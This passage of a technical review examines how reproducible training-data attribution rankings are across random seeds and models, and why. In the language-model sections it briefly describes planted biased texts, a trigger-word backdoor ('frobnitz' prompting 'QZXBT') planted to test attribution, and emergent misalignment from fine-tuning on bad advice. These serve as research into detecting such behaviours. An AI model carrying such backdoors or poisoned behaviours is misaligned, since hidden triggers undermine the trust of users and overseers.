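Here $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms, $\beta$ is the rate of misses, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. A test no better than guessing has $\beta=1-\alpha$, so its score is 0. A score of 1 means the collections are as easy to tell apart as two normal distributions whose means differ by one standard deviation. f-INE tries many thresholds and keeps the $\mu$ furthest from zero.

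To measure consistency, Panda and colleagues trained the MNIST network with several seeds, used each method to select a set of influential images after every run, and averaged the Jaccard similarity over all pairs of runs. They don't state how many images a set contains, although the similarity expected by chance depends on it. The table shows their values converted into overlaps, assuming sets of equal size, and corrected for chance in two hypothetical cases.

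| Method | Mean Jaccard similarity | Approximate overlap | Corrected, if a set is 10% of the data | Corrected, if a set is 50% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.567 | 72% | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.564 | 72% | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| TRAK | 0.736 | 85% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| f-INE | 0.938 | 97% | 0.96 | 0.94 |

f-INE has by far the most consistent sets in both cases, and TRAK comes second. How good influence functions and TracIn look depends heavily on the missing number. It is also puzzling that the two are equally consistent, because Karthikeyan and Søgaard found overlaps of 33% for influence functions and 79% for checkpoint TracIn when they changed the data order on MNIST. The experiments used different networks and probably different damping, and large sets would hide some of the difference. Without the set size, we can't say which explanation is right.

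Panda and colleagues also tested f-INE on a language model. They took LIMA, a collection of instructions with example answers, and added 50 texts that portrayed Joe Biden negatively and 50 that portrayed abortion negatively. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on this mixture with three different seeds. They used ten multiple-choice questions per topic as queries and compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that averages the cosine similarity between gradients over checkpoints.

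Over the whole training set, the average coefficient of variation was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. This result is hard to interpret because the coefficient is unreliable when the mean score is near zero. One planted text in the paper, for example, scores 0.04 under LESS and 2.64 under f-INE. f-INE keeps the most extreme of many values, so few of its scores are likely to be near zero, and this alone could lower the coefficient. Panda and colleagues also found less variation with f-INE among the most influential examples, where small means should be less of a problem, but they do not report how many of those examples reappear with another seed.

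Their test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, used three training runs of a larger image network. The share of wrong labels that f-INE found varied less between runs than the shares found by influence functions, TracIn and TRAK. This test has a similar limitation, because a method can find the same number of wrong labels in two runs without finding the same ones.

### Ranking 5,000 synthetic tasks

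*From Behavior to Provenance* reports the most recent correlations between runs. The model, NanoTabPFN, is trained on 5,000 artificial classification tasks, each with a small table of data. It learns from these tasks to classify rows in tables it has never seen. The attribution methods rank the tasks by their contribution to the model's average performance on 22 real data sets.

*From Behavior to Provenance* reports an average Spearman correlation between rankings of 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn, 0.78 for TRAK and 0.70 for a method that compares the model's internal representations of the tasks. These averages are taken over "seed and checkpoint variants", so some of the agreement may come from checkpoints that share a training history, and the correlation between separate training runs could be lower.

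Influence functions are the most stable method here, although they were the least stable on the handwriting images by every correlation. Here the ranking explains average performance on 22 data sets instead of the loss on one image, and averaging over many predictions probably removes some of the variation between runs. The score of each training task is also an average over the rows of its table. An engineer who wants to explain a single mistake shouldn't expect a correlation of 0.85.

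The paper does not report how many top-ranked tasks reappear in another run. If scores were normally distributed, Spearman correlations of 0.70 and 0.85 would correspond to overlaps of about 41% and 57% between two runs' top 5% of tasks. But this conversion can be quite inaccurate. For checkpoint TracIn on CoMNIST with new initial weights, the Spearman correlation of 0.94 would correspond to a top-10% overlap of 76%, but the measured overlap was 63%.

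### Other results for language models

Two recent papers on language models measure something other than agreement after retraining, though they appear to address the same question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares influence rankings from four language models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B, which belong to the same family but differ in size, share 41.5% of their top-ranked examples and 49.5% of their bottom-ranked ones. The other pairs agree less. Gemma3-4B's rankings are even partly reversed, with 12.5% to 15.2% of its bottom-ranked examples among the top-ranked examples of the other three models.

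The 41.5% figure comes from comparing OLMo2-1B with OLMo2-7B, which differ in size and may have seen different data earlier in training. Two runs of the same model would probably agree more, but the paper did not test this, so the figure does not estimate the effect of changing the seed.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with three different seeds and otherwise identical settings. The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from the rewards they receive. Nautiyal taught the model to answer with the invented word "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained the invented word "frobnitz". A short round of ordinary fine-tuning introduced this habit, and extra rewards then strengthened it. The three finished models showed the habit on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

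An attribution method succeeds on a comparison when it gives a higher score to an answer with the planted word than to another answer from the same group without it. Random guessing would succeed half the time. A version of TracIn that compares gradient directions had success rates of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 for the three seeds, after a correction for how fluent each answer was. Ranking answers by gradient length alone gave 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. A researcher who used only one seed could therefore conclude that only gradient length works or that only direction does, depending on the seed.

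Part of this variation comes from generating the answers, not from training. When Nautiyal generated new answers from the second model without retraining it, the success rate for gradient direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, a drop about two thirds as large as the gap between the first two seeds. With new answers from the first model, the rate fell from 0.49 to 0.45.

Agreement between two lists is also harder to define in reinforcement learning. The model generates the answers it trains on, so two runs with different seeds have few or no examples in common, and top-k overlap no longer applies. Researchers could still compare the prompts behind the top-ranked answers, or the kinds of answers that rank highly. Each of Nautiyal's success rates comes from a single model, so they avoid this problem but don't measure whether a ranking repeats after retraining.

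### Which results can be compared?

| Study | Data and model | What varied | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karthikeyan and Søgaard | 1,000 MNIST images, small convolutional network | Initial weights and data order | Top-10% overlap | 22% to 68%, depending on the method |
| Karthikeyan and Søgaard | About 800 CoMNIST images, small convolutional network | Initial weights and data order | Top-10% overlap | 23% to 65%, depending on the method |
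| Panda and colleagues | Part of MNIST, network with one hidden layer | Training seed | Jaccard similarity of selected sets, size not stated | 0.56 to 0.94, depending on the method |
| Panda and colleagues | LIMA with planted texts, Llama-3.1-8B | Training seed | Coefficient of variation of scores | 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS |
| *From Behavior to Provenance* | 5,000 synthetic tasks, NanoTabPFN | Seeds and checkpoints | Spearman correlation | 0.70 to 0.85, depending on the method |
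| Nautiyal | Generated answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Training seed and generated answers | Success rate at finding a planted habit, gradient direction | 0.45 to 0.63 |
| *From Reweighting to Rewriting* | OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B | Size of the model | Overlap of top-ranked examples | 41.5% |

Only the two results from Karthikeyan and Søgaard are directly comparable, since they use the same methods, cut-off and kinds of variation. The Jaccard similarities from Panda and colleagues could also be compared with these if the size of the selected sets were known. The Spearman correlations describe the whole ranking, and the coefficient of variation describes scores rather than ranks. The table can't show that rankings become more stable as models get larger, because the statistic changes along with the model.

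The best available estimate for the engineer is therefore an overlap of roughly 60% in the top 10% of the data, measured on tiny networks with the more stable methods. Her training set is 50 times as large, and her list has only ten examples. None of these experiments tested a list that short, which could be more or less stable depending on how the scores are distributed.

### Almost no evidence from large-scale pretraining

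The Llama experiment provides little evidence about pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from a very large collection of text. Panda and colleagues began each run with the same pretrained model and fine-tuned it on a small set of instructions. A pretraining run would start from random weights, so its rankings could differ much more.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the texts that helped to form induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the same text. To check their rankings, they removed or repeated highly ranked texts and retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, from the pretraining phase. They deliberately kept the original random seeds and data order so that only the chosen texts changed. This design is sensible for measuring the effect of the texts, but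 it can't show whether another seed would lead to the same ranking.

The paper also lists stability across seeds among its additional checks. But the scoring has random steps, including the random word sequences used to test the induction heads and the sampling in the Hessian approximation, so a result across seeds is evidence about retraining only if a new model was trained for each seed. Chen and colleagues did not retrain the larger OLMo-2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, because of the cost. They instead examined the kinds of text at the top of the ranking.

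Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They then checked whether influence functions find the sentences that taught a model a particular grammatical rule or fact. They trained models of several sizes but used only one seed for training and attribution, which they name as a limitation. Reproducing all of their experiments takes about 730 hours on a graphics processor, so repeating them all with a second seed would take about another 730 hours.

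These models are small by current standards, and the scores covered only a sample of about 5 million sentences. A list of ten documents would be a far smaller share of a full pretraining corpus than any list in the handwriting experiments was of its training data. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many of those ten documents would reappear if a developer pretrained the same model again with a new seed. There appears to be no such measurement for image generators either.

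## Why do some rankings repeat better than others?

Karthikeyan and Søgaard applied every method to the same networks and images, but some rankings repeated far better than others, so the methods' formulas must react differently to the same changes in the network. Larger experiments on text suggest that the data and the starting point of training also matter.

### Flat directions and damping

Influence functions multiply gradients by the inverse of the Hessian. The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions $v_j$ (its eigenvectors), and the loss has its own curvature $\lambda_j$ (the eigenvalue) along each of them. With a damping term $\delta$, the score is

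$$\text{score}_i=\frac1n\sum_j \frac{(g_q\cdot v_j)(g_i\cdot v_j)}{\lambda_j+\delta}.$$

An influence function adds up contributions from different directions in parameter space. Each contribution is the product of the training and test gradients along that direction, divided by the damped curvature. Without damping, a direction with a curvature of 0.001 gets 1,000 times the weight of one with a curvature of 1. But moving the parameters along such a flat direction hardly changes the loss, so two training runs can end far apart along it. The formula therefore gives the most weight to directions in which the two networks may have little in common.

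Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues point out in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that most eigenvalues of a deep network are close to zero and some are negative. In their experiments with ResNet, a common type of image network, the lowest eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularization was about 0.0001. Damping would have to exceed 5 to make every denominator positive.

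Negative eigenvalues can reverse a score. Suppose the curvature along one direction is 0.02 in run A and −0.02 in run B. The weight of this direction, $1/(\lambda+\delta)$, then depends heavily on the damping:

| Damping | Weight in run A | Weight in run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33 | −100 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

With a damping of 0.01, the direction's weight is three times as large in magnitude in run B and has the opposite sign, so examples that look helpful in one run can look harmful in the other. Many such reversals would produce correlations near zero, like those Karthikeyan and Søgaard found for influence functions. With a damping of 1, the two weights are almost equal.

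However, if the damping is much larger than every eigenvalue, all the denominators are about equal, and influence functions give the same ranking as the gradient dot product. The dot product's top lists repeated much better on MNIST, so raising the damping enough should close that gap. The ranking would then repeat better only because the damping had removed the correction for curvature. Anyone who publishes an overlap for influence functions should therefore also publish the damping.

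Schioppa and colleagues recommend dropping the flat directions. They use Arnoldi iteration to find the directions whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and calculate influence using only those. This removes the most unstable terms, but it also removes any real influence along the flat directions.

### Small differences that grow during training

Two runs can also drift apart when almost everything about them is the same. Schioppa and colleagues prove a limit on how far a small change in the loss can move the parameters:

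$$\lVert\theta'_T-\theta_T\rVert\;\le\; C\,\varepsilon\, S\,\bigl(1+e^{2AS}\bigr).$$

Here $\theta_T$ and $\theta'_T$ are the parameters after $T$ steps with and without the change, $\varepsilon$ is its size, and $S$ is the sum of all learning rates so far. $C$ limits how much the change affects the gradients, and $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary from one point to another. The limit grows exponentially as training continues.

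To see whether real networks come close to this limit, Schioppa and colleagues took partly trained versions of ResNet and the language model BERT and continued training with slightly more weight on 16 examples. Even with the same batches and dropout, the distance from the unchanged run grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. They expect random differences between runs to increase the divergence. This divergence affects all gradient-based scores, because they depend on the parameters, and dividing by small eigenvalues can magnify it further.

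Studies disagree on whether larger networks make the problem worse. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) reported that influence functions become less accurate as networks get deeper and wider, and linked this to a rise in the largest eigenvalue. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the experiment on Iris, a data set of 150 flowers with four measurements each. They trained every network 50 times, removed 40 flowers one at a time, retrained the last layer, and compared the predicted changes in loss with the measured ones. Neither depth nor width had a statistically significant effect on how well the two matched.

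Epifano and colleagues suspect that the usual way of testing influence functions causes much of their apparent fragility. When they removed an MNIST image and continued training, the loss on the query fluctuated, which suggests that the network had left the minimum it started from. But their results for larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were also poor, so the Iris experiment isn't conclusive. They also measured accuracy rather than agreement between seeds. The largest eigenvalue is probably the wrong one to use for studying agreement, because the inverse Hessian shrinks the contribution of steep directions.

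### Credit for coming first

Step-by-step TracIn doesn't use a Hessian, but it depends strongly on the order of the data. Suppose 20 almost identical images each reduce the network's remaining error on the query by 10%. With a squared-error loss, the gradients for the training image and the query are both proportional to the remaining error, so the credit each image gets is proportional to the square of that error. When the network reaches the twentieth image, only $0.9^{19}=13.5\%$ of the error is left, so the first image gets about 55 times as much credit as the last.

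After a reshuffle, a different image comes first and gets the most credit, even though the network learns the same thing from all 20 images together. This would explain why a new data order hurt ideal TracIn so much more than the checkpoint version, which gives identical images the same score. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by adding groups of similar images to the training data and tracking which rank highest.

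Both versions of TracIn leave out another effect of order. Let $J_t$ be the change in the parameters at step $t$ for a small increase in the weight of example $i$. For ordinary gradient descent, differentiating the update rule gives

$$J_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,J_t-\eta_t\, g_i(\theta_t),$$

where the last term applies only if step $t$ uses example $i$. The factor $I-\eta_t H_t$ describes how later training carries an earlier change forward. Schioppa and colleagues show that TracIn omits the part with $H_t$, so it simply adds up the separate steps.

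TracIn leaves out how much later training steps grow or shrink a change in the weights, and this factor can be large. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a constant curvature of −5, a change grows by 5% per step and is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. With a curvature of +5, only 0.6% of it remains. The factor depends on the path of each run, so a score that included it could well differ more between seeds. Some of TracIn's stability may therefore come from leaving out an unstable part of the effect it is supposed to estimate.

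### Similarity that comes from the inputs and labels

The gradient dot product and representer points have fairly stable top lists, and the structure of a gradient suggests why. In a fully connected first layer, the gradient for an image is the product of the input $x_i$ and an error signal $d_i$ that comes back from the later layers. The dot product of two such gradients is

$$g_i\cdot g_q=(d_i\cdot d_q)\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

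The factor $x_i\cdot x_q$ compares only the two images, so it is the same in every run. A new seed can change only the error signals. In a convolutional layer, the same kind of product applies to pairs of image patches.

The last layer has a similar formula, with the features $f$ in place of the inputs:

$$g_i\cdot g_q=(e_i\cdot e_q)\,(f_i\cdot f_q),\qquad e_i=p_i-y_i.$$

Here $p_i$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y_i$ the correct label. With two classes, $e_i\cdot e_q$ is positive for every seed when the two images have the same label and negative when they don't. In most networks the features cannot be negative, so the labels alone determine the sign of the whole product.

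The labels may therefore explain why the gradient cosine has high correlation but low overlap on handwritten letters. Sorting the images by label would separate the two classes in the same way.

Comparing internal representations doesn't always give stable rankings, and in *From Behavior to Provenance* it was the least stable of the four methods. Two networks can learn different features from the same data, and the formula doesn't include the similarity between the inputs themselves, which would stay the same after retraining and help compensate. Each training example in that paper is also a whole table of artificial data, and two such tables may look less alike than two photographs of dogs.

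### Interchangeable examples

Near-duplicates can make even a perfect method look unstable if their order changes between runs. Suppose the engineer's data set has 100 nearly identical photographs of a fish, which fill the top 100 places in both runs. If their order is random, her two top-ten lists will share only one photograph on average, even though the top-100 lists overlap completely.

*From Behavior to Provenance* tests this idea with artificial training tasks whose origin is known. Each task comes with a record of the mechanisms that generated it, such as missing values or a shortcut, a misleading clue to the answer. To score a mechanism, the researchers average the scores of all tasks that contain it:

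$$p_c=\frac{N}{\sum_i z_{ic}}\sum_i \tilde a_i\, z_{ic}.$$

Here $z_{ic}$ is 1 if task $i$ contains mechanism $c$ and 0 otherwise, $N$ is the number of tasks, and $\tilde a_i$ is the attribution score of task $i$ divided by the sum of all absolute scores in the run. The mechanisms are then ranked for each run, and the table gives the Spearman correlations between these rankings.

| Method | Single tasks | Mechanisms | Share of the shortfall from 1 removed |
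|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 | 40% |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 | 20% |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 | 27% |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 7% |

Averaging scores over random groups of tasks would not produce such a gain. Suppose task $i$ has the score $u_i+\epsilon_i$, where $u_i$ is the same in every run and $\epsilon_i$ is independent noise. The average over $m$ random tasks has signal variance $\sigma_u^2/m$ and noise variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2/m$. Their ratio is the same as for single tasks, so the averages would repeat no better than the original scores.

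The gain therefore suggests that tasks with the same mechanism either share a lasting influence or that one gains credit when another loses it, as interchangeable examples would. The gain is modest, though, and most of the disagreement remains after grouping. Its exact size is also uncertain, because the paper's introduction gives 0.82 for tasks and 0.86 for mechanisms instead of 0.85 and 0.91. An engineer could try something similar by adding up the scores of near-duplicate photographs before making her list.

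### Self-influence in larger text models

Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, found much higher agreement for self-influence, the score of an example on itself. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. When the query and the training example are the same, the influence function becomes

$$\text{score}_i=\frac1n\sum_j\frac{(g_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\lambda_j+\delta}.$$

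Self-influence is a sum of terms with squared numerators, so if the denominators are positive, the terms can't cancel, and changing the gradient's sign doesn't change the score. TracIn's self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, summed over checkpoints. A hard example will usually have a long gradient in every run.

They tested two models. The first, LongT5-base, is a language model with 220 million parameters that can read long texts. They fine-tuned it on 276,000 examples from Natural Questions, which pairs real Google searches with passages from Wikipedia. The second was a translation model with 60 million parameters, trained from scratch. They used it to score Paracrawl, a collection of 100 million German and English sentence pairs from the web.

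The two runs compared for each model differed in batch size, data order and initialization all at once. The influence functions use Arnoldi iteration with 30 eigenvectors, and the TracIn scores use the checkpoint form of the method. "First layers" and "last layers" mean that the scores use gradients from only those parts of the network. Each cell shows the overlap of the top 10%, followed by the Spearman correlation.

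| Layers and method | LongT5, Natural Questions | Translation model, Paracrawl |
|---|---|---|
| First layers, influence functions | 78% / 0.78 | 41% / 0.73 |
| First layers, TracIn | 80% / 0.94 | 63% / 0.87 |
| Last layers, influence functions | 88% / 0.93 | 51% / 0.73 |
| Last layers, TracIn | 87% / 0.95 | 65% / 0.90 |
| All layers, influence functions | 78% / 0.80 | 45% / 0.77 |

After correcting for chance, the highest overlap is 0.86 and the lowest is 0.34. The last layers gave more stable top lists than the first layers with both methods and both models. For TracIn on Paracrawl, though, the difference was only about one point. Bejan and colleagues could not test TracIn on all layers because it was too slow.

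Recomputing influence functions for LongT5 with 100 eigenvectors instead of 30, without retraining the model, gave an overlap of 94% to 97% and a correlation of 0.99. The settings of the scoring method therefore account for only a small part of the disagreement after retraining.

Bejan and colleagues conclude that self-influence is stable enough for finding outliers. This seems fair for LongT5, but each figure in the table comes from a single pair of runs, so it is unclear how much another pair would differ. Stable lists can also still miss the errors an engineer wants to find. In a sample that human experts had checked, none of the mislabeled examples were in the top 20%.

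Self-influence itself probably does not explain the improvement over Karthikeyan and Søgaard's results either. They used ordinary queries and got overlaps of about 30% with influence functions, but they also inverted the full Hessian, whereas Arnoldi iteration drops the flat directions. TracIn allows a fairer comparison because it does not use a Hessian. Its self-influence rankings on Paracrawl overlapped by 63% to 65%, about the same as its 61% to 62% for ordinary queries on small image sets. All of these networks were trained from scratch, so self-influence seems to have made little difference to TracIn.

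### Does the pretrained start explain the gap?

Bejan and colleagues fine-tuned a LongT5 model that was already pretrained on a large amount of text, so its two runs started from the same pretrained weights. Changing the initialization seed probably altered few of those weights, if any. The translation models started from different random weights. Starting from the same weights would keep the features of two networks similar, which could explain why LongT5's lists agree so well, especially for the last layers.

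But the two experiments differ in several other ways. Bejan and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of Paracrawl is noise, so the cut-off for the top 10% falls among a huge number of bad sentence pairs with similar scores. Small changes can then push many of them across it. In Natural Questions, a smaller group of examples may stand out in every run.

The correlations support this explanation. If scores were normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.78 would give a top-10% overlap of about 56%, but LongT5's first layers reached 78% with influence functions. For Paracrawl, a correlation of 0.73 would give about 50%, close to the measured 41% and 51%. Of the two rankings, only LongT5's is much more stable at the top than its overall correlation suggests.

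The amount of training per example also differs. LongT5 trained for 261,000 steps with batches of 128, so it trained on each question about 120 times. The translation model trained for 200,000 steps with the same batch size. If each place in a batch held one sentence pair, a run would cover at most 25.6 million of the 100 million pairs, and another run would cover a different selection. But according to the paper's limitations section, the Paracrawl scores came from a model trained on clean data. If so, that model might never have trained on most of the sentences it scored.

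The scoring methods also differed. TracIn used three checkpoints and compressed each gradient to 1,024 numbers for LongT5, but used one checkpoint and 30 numbers for Paracrawl. The influence functions for Paracrawl also used eigenvectors from a model trained on a different translation data set.

Other studies suggest that a shared pretrained start is neither necessary nor sufficient for close agreement. Influence functions also repeated well in *From Behavior to Provenance*, where the model started without pretrained weights, although part of that agreement may come from checkpoints of the same run. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Its runs therefore shared most of their weights throughout training, but the correlations between seeds were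 only 0.75 to 0.85.

Starting from pretrained weights probably makes LongT5's rankings more stable, but these results can't show how much. A direct test would be to train LongT5 on Natural Questions twice from the pretrained weights and twice from random weights, using the same scoring method each time. Training from random weights would probably produce a much worse model, which could also affect the rankings, so it would help to fine-tune two versions that were pretrained separately as well.

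### A new seed compared with a new model

Engineers sometimes want to calculate scores on a small model and use them for a larger one, because this takes less computation. Bejan and colleagues tested how well rankings carry over between versions of LongT5 with 220 million and 770 million parameters. They also compared two versions of the same size with different attention, the mechanism that determines which other words the model uses when it processes a word. One version uses only nearby words, while the other also uses summaries of longer stretches of text.

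They also measured churn, the share of test examples that exactly one of two models gets right. If only model A is right on 9% of the test examples and only model B is right on another 10%, the churn is 19%, even though the two models' accuracies differ by only one percentage point. The table shows churn alongside the top-10% overlap and Spearman correlation of self-influence, calculated with influence functions.

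| What changed | Churn | First layers | All layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size and seeds | 8.6% | 78% / 0.78 | 78% / 0.80 | 88% / 0.93 |
| Model size | 12.8% | 68% / 0.63 | 68% / 0.62 | 42% / 0.43 |
| Type of attention | 13.5% | 61% / 0.59 | 60% / 0.59 | 42% / 0.29 |

Changing the model's size or attention type reduces agreement between rankings more than changing the seeds and batch size does. The last layers give the most stable rankings when only the training settings change, but the least stable when the model changes. This is probably because first-layer gradients contain the input, which both models share, while last-layer gradients contain features that each model learns separately. The result also fits the idea that starting from the same pretrained weights helps the last layers most, since models of different sizes can't share those weights.

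Bejan and colleagues see a strong link between churn and unstable rankings, but with only three comparisons, it is hard to separate the effect of churn from the effects of the changes that caused it. Churn is also a rough guide to stability at best. It was about one and a half times as high between the two model sizes as between seeds, but the overlap fell by more than half for the last layers and by only ten points for the first layers.

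Paulo and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer language models. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Their training sets each contain 5,900 pieces of bad advice about cars, careers or education. They ranked these examples by their effect on the model's answers to 44 test questions, using several sizes of Qwen and Llama as well as OLMo 3 7B.

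On the car advice, the Spearman correlation was 0.3 to 0.6 between most pairs of models and 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds of the same model. If the scores were normally distributed, the top 10% of examples would overlap by roughly 22% to 40% between models and 53% to 63% between seeds. On career and education advice, some pairs of models had negative correlations, so examples that ranked high for one model tended to rank low for the other.

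Some of the difference between seeds may come from the models' generated answers rather than from training. Paulo and colleagues had each fine-tuned model generate ten answers per test question and calculated the query gradient from those answers, so new answers would change the gradient even without retraining. When they compare different models, part of the disagreement may also come from the answers rather than the training data.

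The 41.5% overlap between OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* is well above chance. Each list contains 1,600 of 64,000 examples, so two random lists would share only 2.5% on average. Corrected for chance, the overlap is 0.40. The rankings are averaged over 300 questions that a model should decline to answer, and both models saw the training data in the same order, which probably both increase agreement.

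One model's ranking can be useful for another model even when the two models' rankings differ. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used the ranking from OLMo2-1B to choose training examples for the other three models, and rewrote the answers in those examples. This generally changed the models' behaviour much more than rewriting random examples, and in some cases more than using the model's own ranking. This could be because different examples at the top of the two rankings teach the same thing.

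Paulo and colleagues found that removing data based on influence scores worked less well when the scores were borrowed from another model. When they used OLMo 3 7B's own scores for career advice, removing the 20% most influential examples lowered the rate of harmful answers from about 45% to 40%, while removing the 20% least influential raised it to almost 55%. Scores from most other models produced a smaller gap. Borrowing from a model in the same family didn't reliably help, and for some Qwen and Llama models the best borrowed scores came from a different family.

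## Is the true effect of removing data itself reproducible?

On a small data set, an engineer can skip attribution scores and measure leave-one-out effects directly. In their handwriting experiments, Karthikeyan and Søgaard retrained each network from the same initial weights, leaving out a different image each time. They then repeated this with different initial weights, data orders or batch sizes and compared the resulting rankings of the images.

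Each cell in the table gives the overlap of the top 10%, followed by the Pearson and Spearman correlations. In the last row, each ranking uses effects averaged over 20 runs.

| What changed | MNIST | CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 18.8% / 0.04 / 0.04 | 11.6% / 0.01 / 0.00 |
| Data order | 16.6% / 0.11 / 0.05 | 10.3% / 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Batch size | 27.4% / 0.15 / 0.12 | 13.2% / 0.01 / 0.02 |
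| Weights and order | 17.5% / 0.24 / 0.05 | 10.3% / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Weights and order, averages of 20 runs | 25.8% / 0.60 / 0.13 | 9.8% / 0.01 / −0.01 |

Random rankings would overlap by 10%, so the measured effects on CoMNIST hardly repeat. On MNIST with new initial weights, the overlap after correction for chance is only 0.10. In the comparisons without averaging, every scoring method had a higher overlap than the measured effects. Removing each image in turn and retraining with a single seed would therefore give a less reproducible list of the most influential images than using a scoring method.

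Karthikeyan and Søgaard conclude that the leave-one-out effect can't serve as a gold standard for attribution methods. That is fair for a single retraining, but the average effect over many seeds could still be well defined, even if one seed gives a poor estimate of it.

Averaging over 20 runs helped on MNIST but not on CoMNIST, and the gain on MNIST was smaller than one might expect. If the noise is independent between runs, averaging $R$ runs should raise the reliability from $r$ to $Rr/(1+(R-1)r)$. The Spearman correlation should then have risen from 0.05 to about 0.51, but it reached only 0.13. This may be because 0.05 is an average over 200 queries. If the effects repeat almost perfectly for a few queries and hardly at all for the rest, averaging more runs raises the mean correlation only a little.

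### Effects smaller than the noise

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, studied individual pairs of a training image and a query. They used tiny data sets so that they could retrain with each image left out in turn. One had 150 training images of three MNIST digits and 900 queries, and the other had 500 training images and 500 queries from CIFAR-10. They trained a small convolutional network with ten seeds on each full training set and on each version with an image removed. They kept the last five checkpoints of every run, which gave 50 models per training set.

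For many pairs, the standard deviation of the effect was larger than its average absolute size. If the effects are normally distributed, this happens when their mean is less than about 0.7 standard deviations from zero. Even at that limit, almost one retraining in four gives the wrong sign, so the engineer would mistake a helpful image for a harmful one.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the mean effect of each pair differs from zero. A p-value near 0 means the effect is distinguishable from noise. The table gives the average p-value over all pairs.

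| Training data | New initial weights | New batches, same initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST images | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | 0.692 | 0.487 or 0.623 |

The paper gives two different values for the last case. On MNIST, almost every image had a detectable effect when the initial weights stayed the same. Many of these effects were no longer detectable with new initial weights.

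The size of the training set made no consistent difference. With new initial weights, the average p-value was 0.058 for 30 MNIST images, 0.714 for 90 and 0.374 for 180. For the full set of 60,000 images it was 0.761, based on a sample of 1,000 pairs.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effects of removing data become less reliable as models get more complex. A pretrained vision transformer, a larger type of image network, had average p-values of 0.786 on MNIST and 0.777 on CIFAR-10, with almost no stable pairs. The evidence from the smaller networks is weaker. On MNIST, the average p-value was 0.025 with two convolutional layers and 0.370 with three, but an appendix lists the second figure under new initial weights. The two-layer network averaged 0.331 under that condition, so the third layer may have made little difference.

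These p-values are more useful for comparing experiments than as probabilities. If no image had any effect, a valid test would give an average of 0.5, yet several of the averages are higher. This is probably because the variance formula uses every pairing of the 50 complete models with the 50 reduced models, including pairs that started from different weights. That overstates the noise in a comparison between models with the same starting weights. But the test also treats the 2,500 comparisons as independent, which understates the noise because they come from only ten seeds.

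An attribution method's scores can also be steadier than the true effects they estimate. When models were retrained on MNIST from new initial weights, the gradient cosine had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the true effects. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfidence. They recommend using attribution only for pairs whose true effects have little noise. Such pairs are rare, but they appeared in all their experiments with convolutional networks.

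### How many retrainings would one effect need?

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that estimating a single leave-one-out effect to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models. Suppose the loss on the engineer's photograph varies between seeds with a standard deviation ten times the effect of removing one image. If she trains $R$ models with the image and $R$ without it, all with independent seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $10\sqrt{2/R}$ times the effect. Reducing the standard error to half the effect takes 800 models of each kind. Doing this for all 50,000 images would take about 40 million models.

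The effect of removing examples does become detectable when averaged over enough runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a small network trained on a data set about concrete. The network's outputs varied much more with the seed than with which examples were removed, so predicted and measured outputs had a correlation close to zero for single runs. The correlation became much clearer when the outputs were averaged over a very large number of seeds. The models trained on the full and reduced data used independent seeds, so this result doesn't depend on matching the runs.

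Some researchers have tried to avoid the noise by not retraining from scratch. Koh and Liang, for instance, continued training the finished model with the example removed. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) warns that the result may then reflect the additional training steps instead of the missing example, especially if the model had not converged.

### Removing half of the data

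The usual alternative is to remove many examples at once. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, often half of the examples, and train new models on each one. They measure the models' output for a query, called the retraining target, and judge the attribution scores by how well they predict it. The prediction for each subset is usually the sum of its examples' scores.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the two agree:

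$$\text{LDS}=\frac1Q\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\operatorname{Spearman}_S\bigl(G_q(S),\,F_q(S)\bigr).$$

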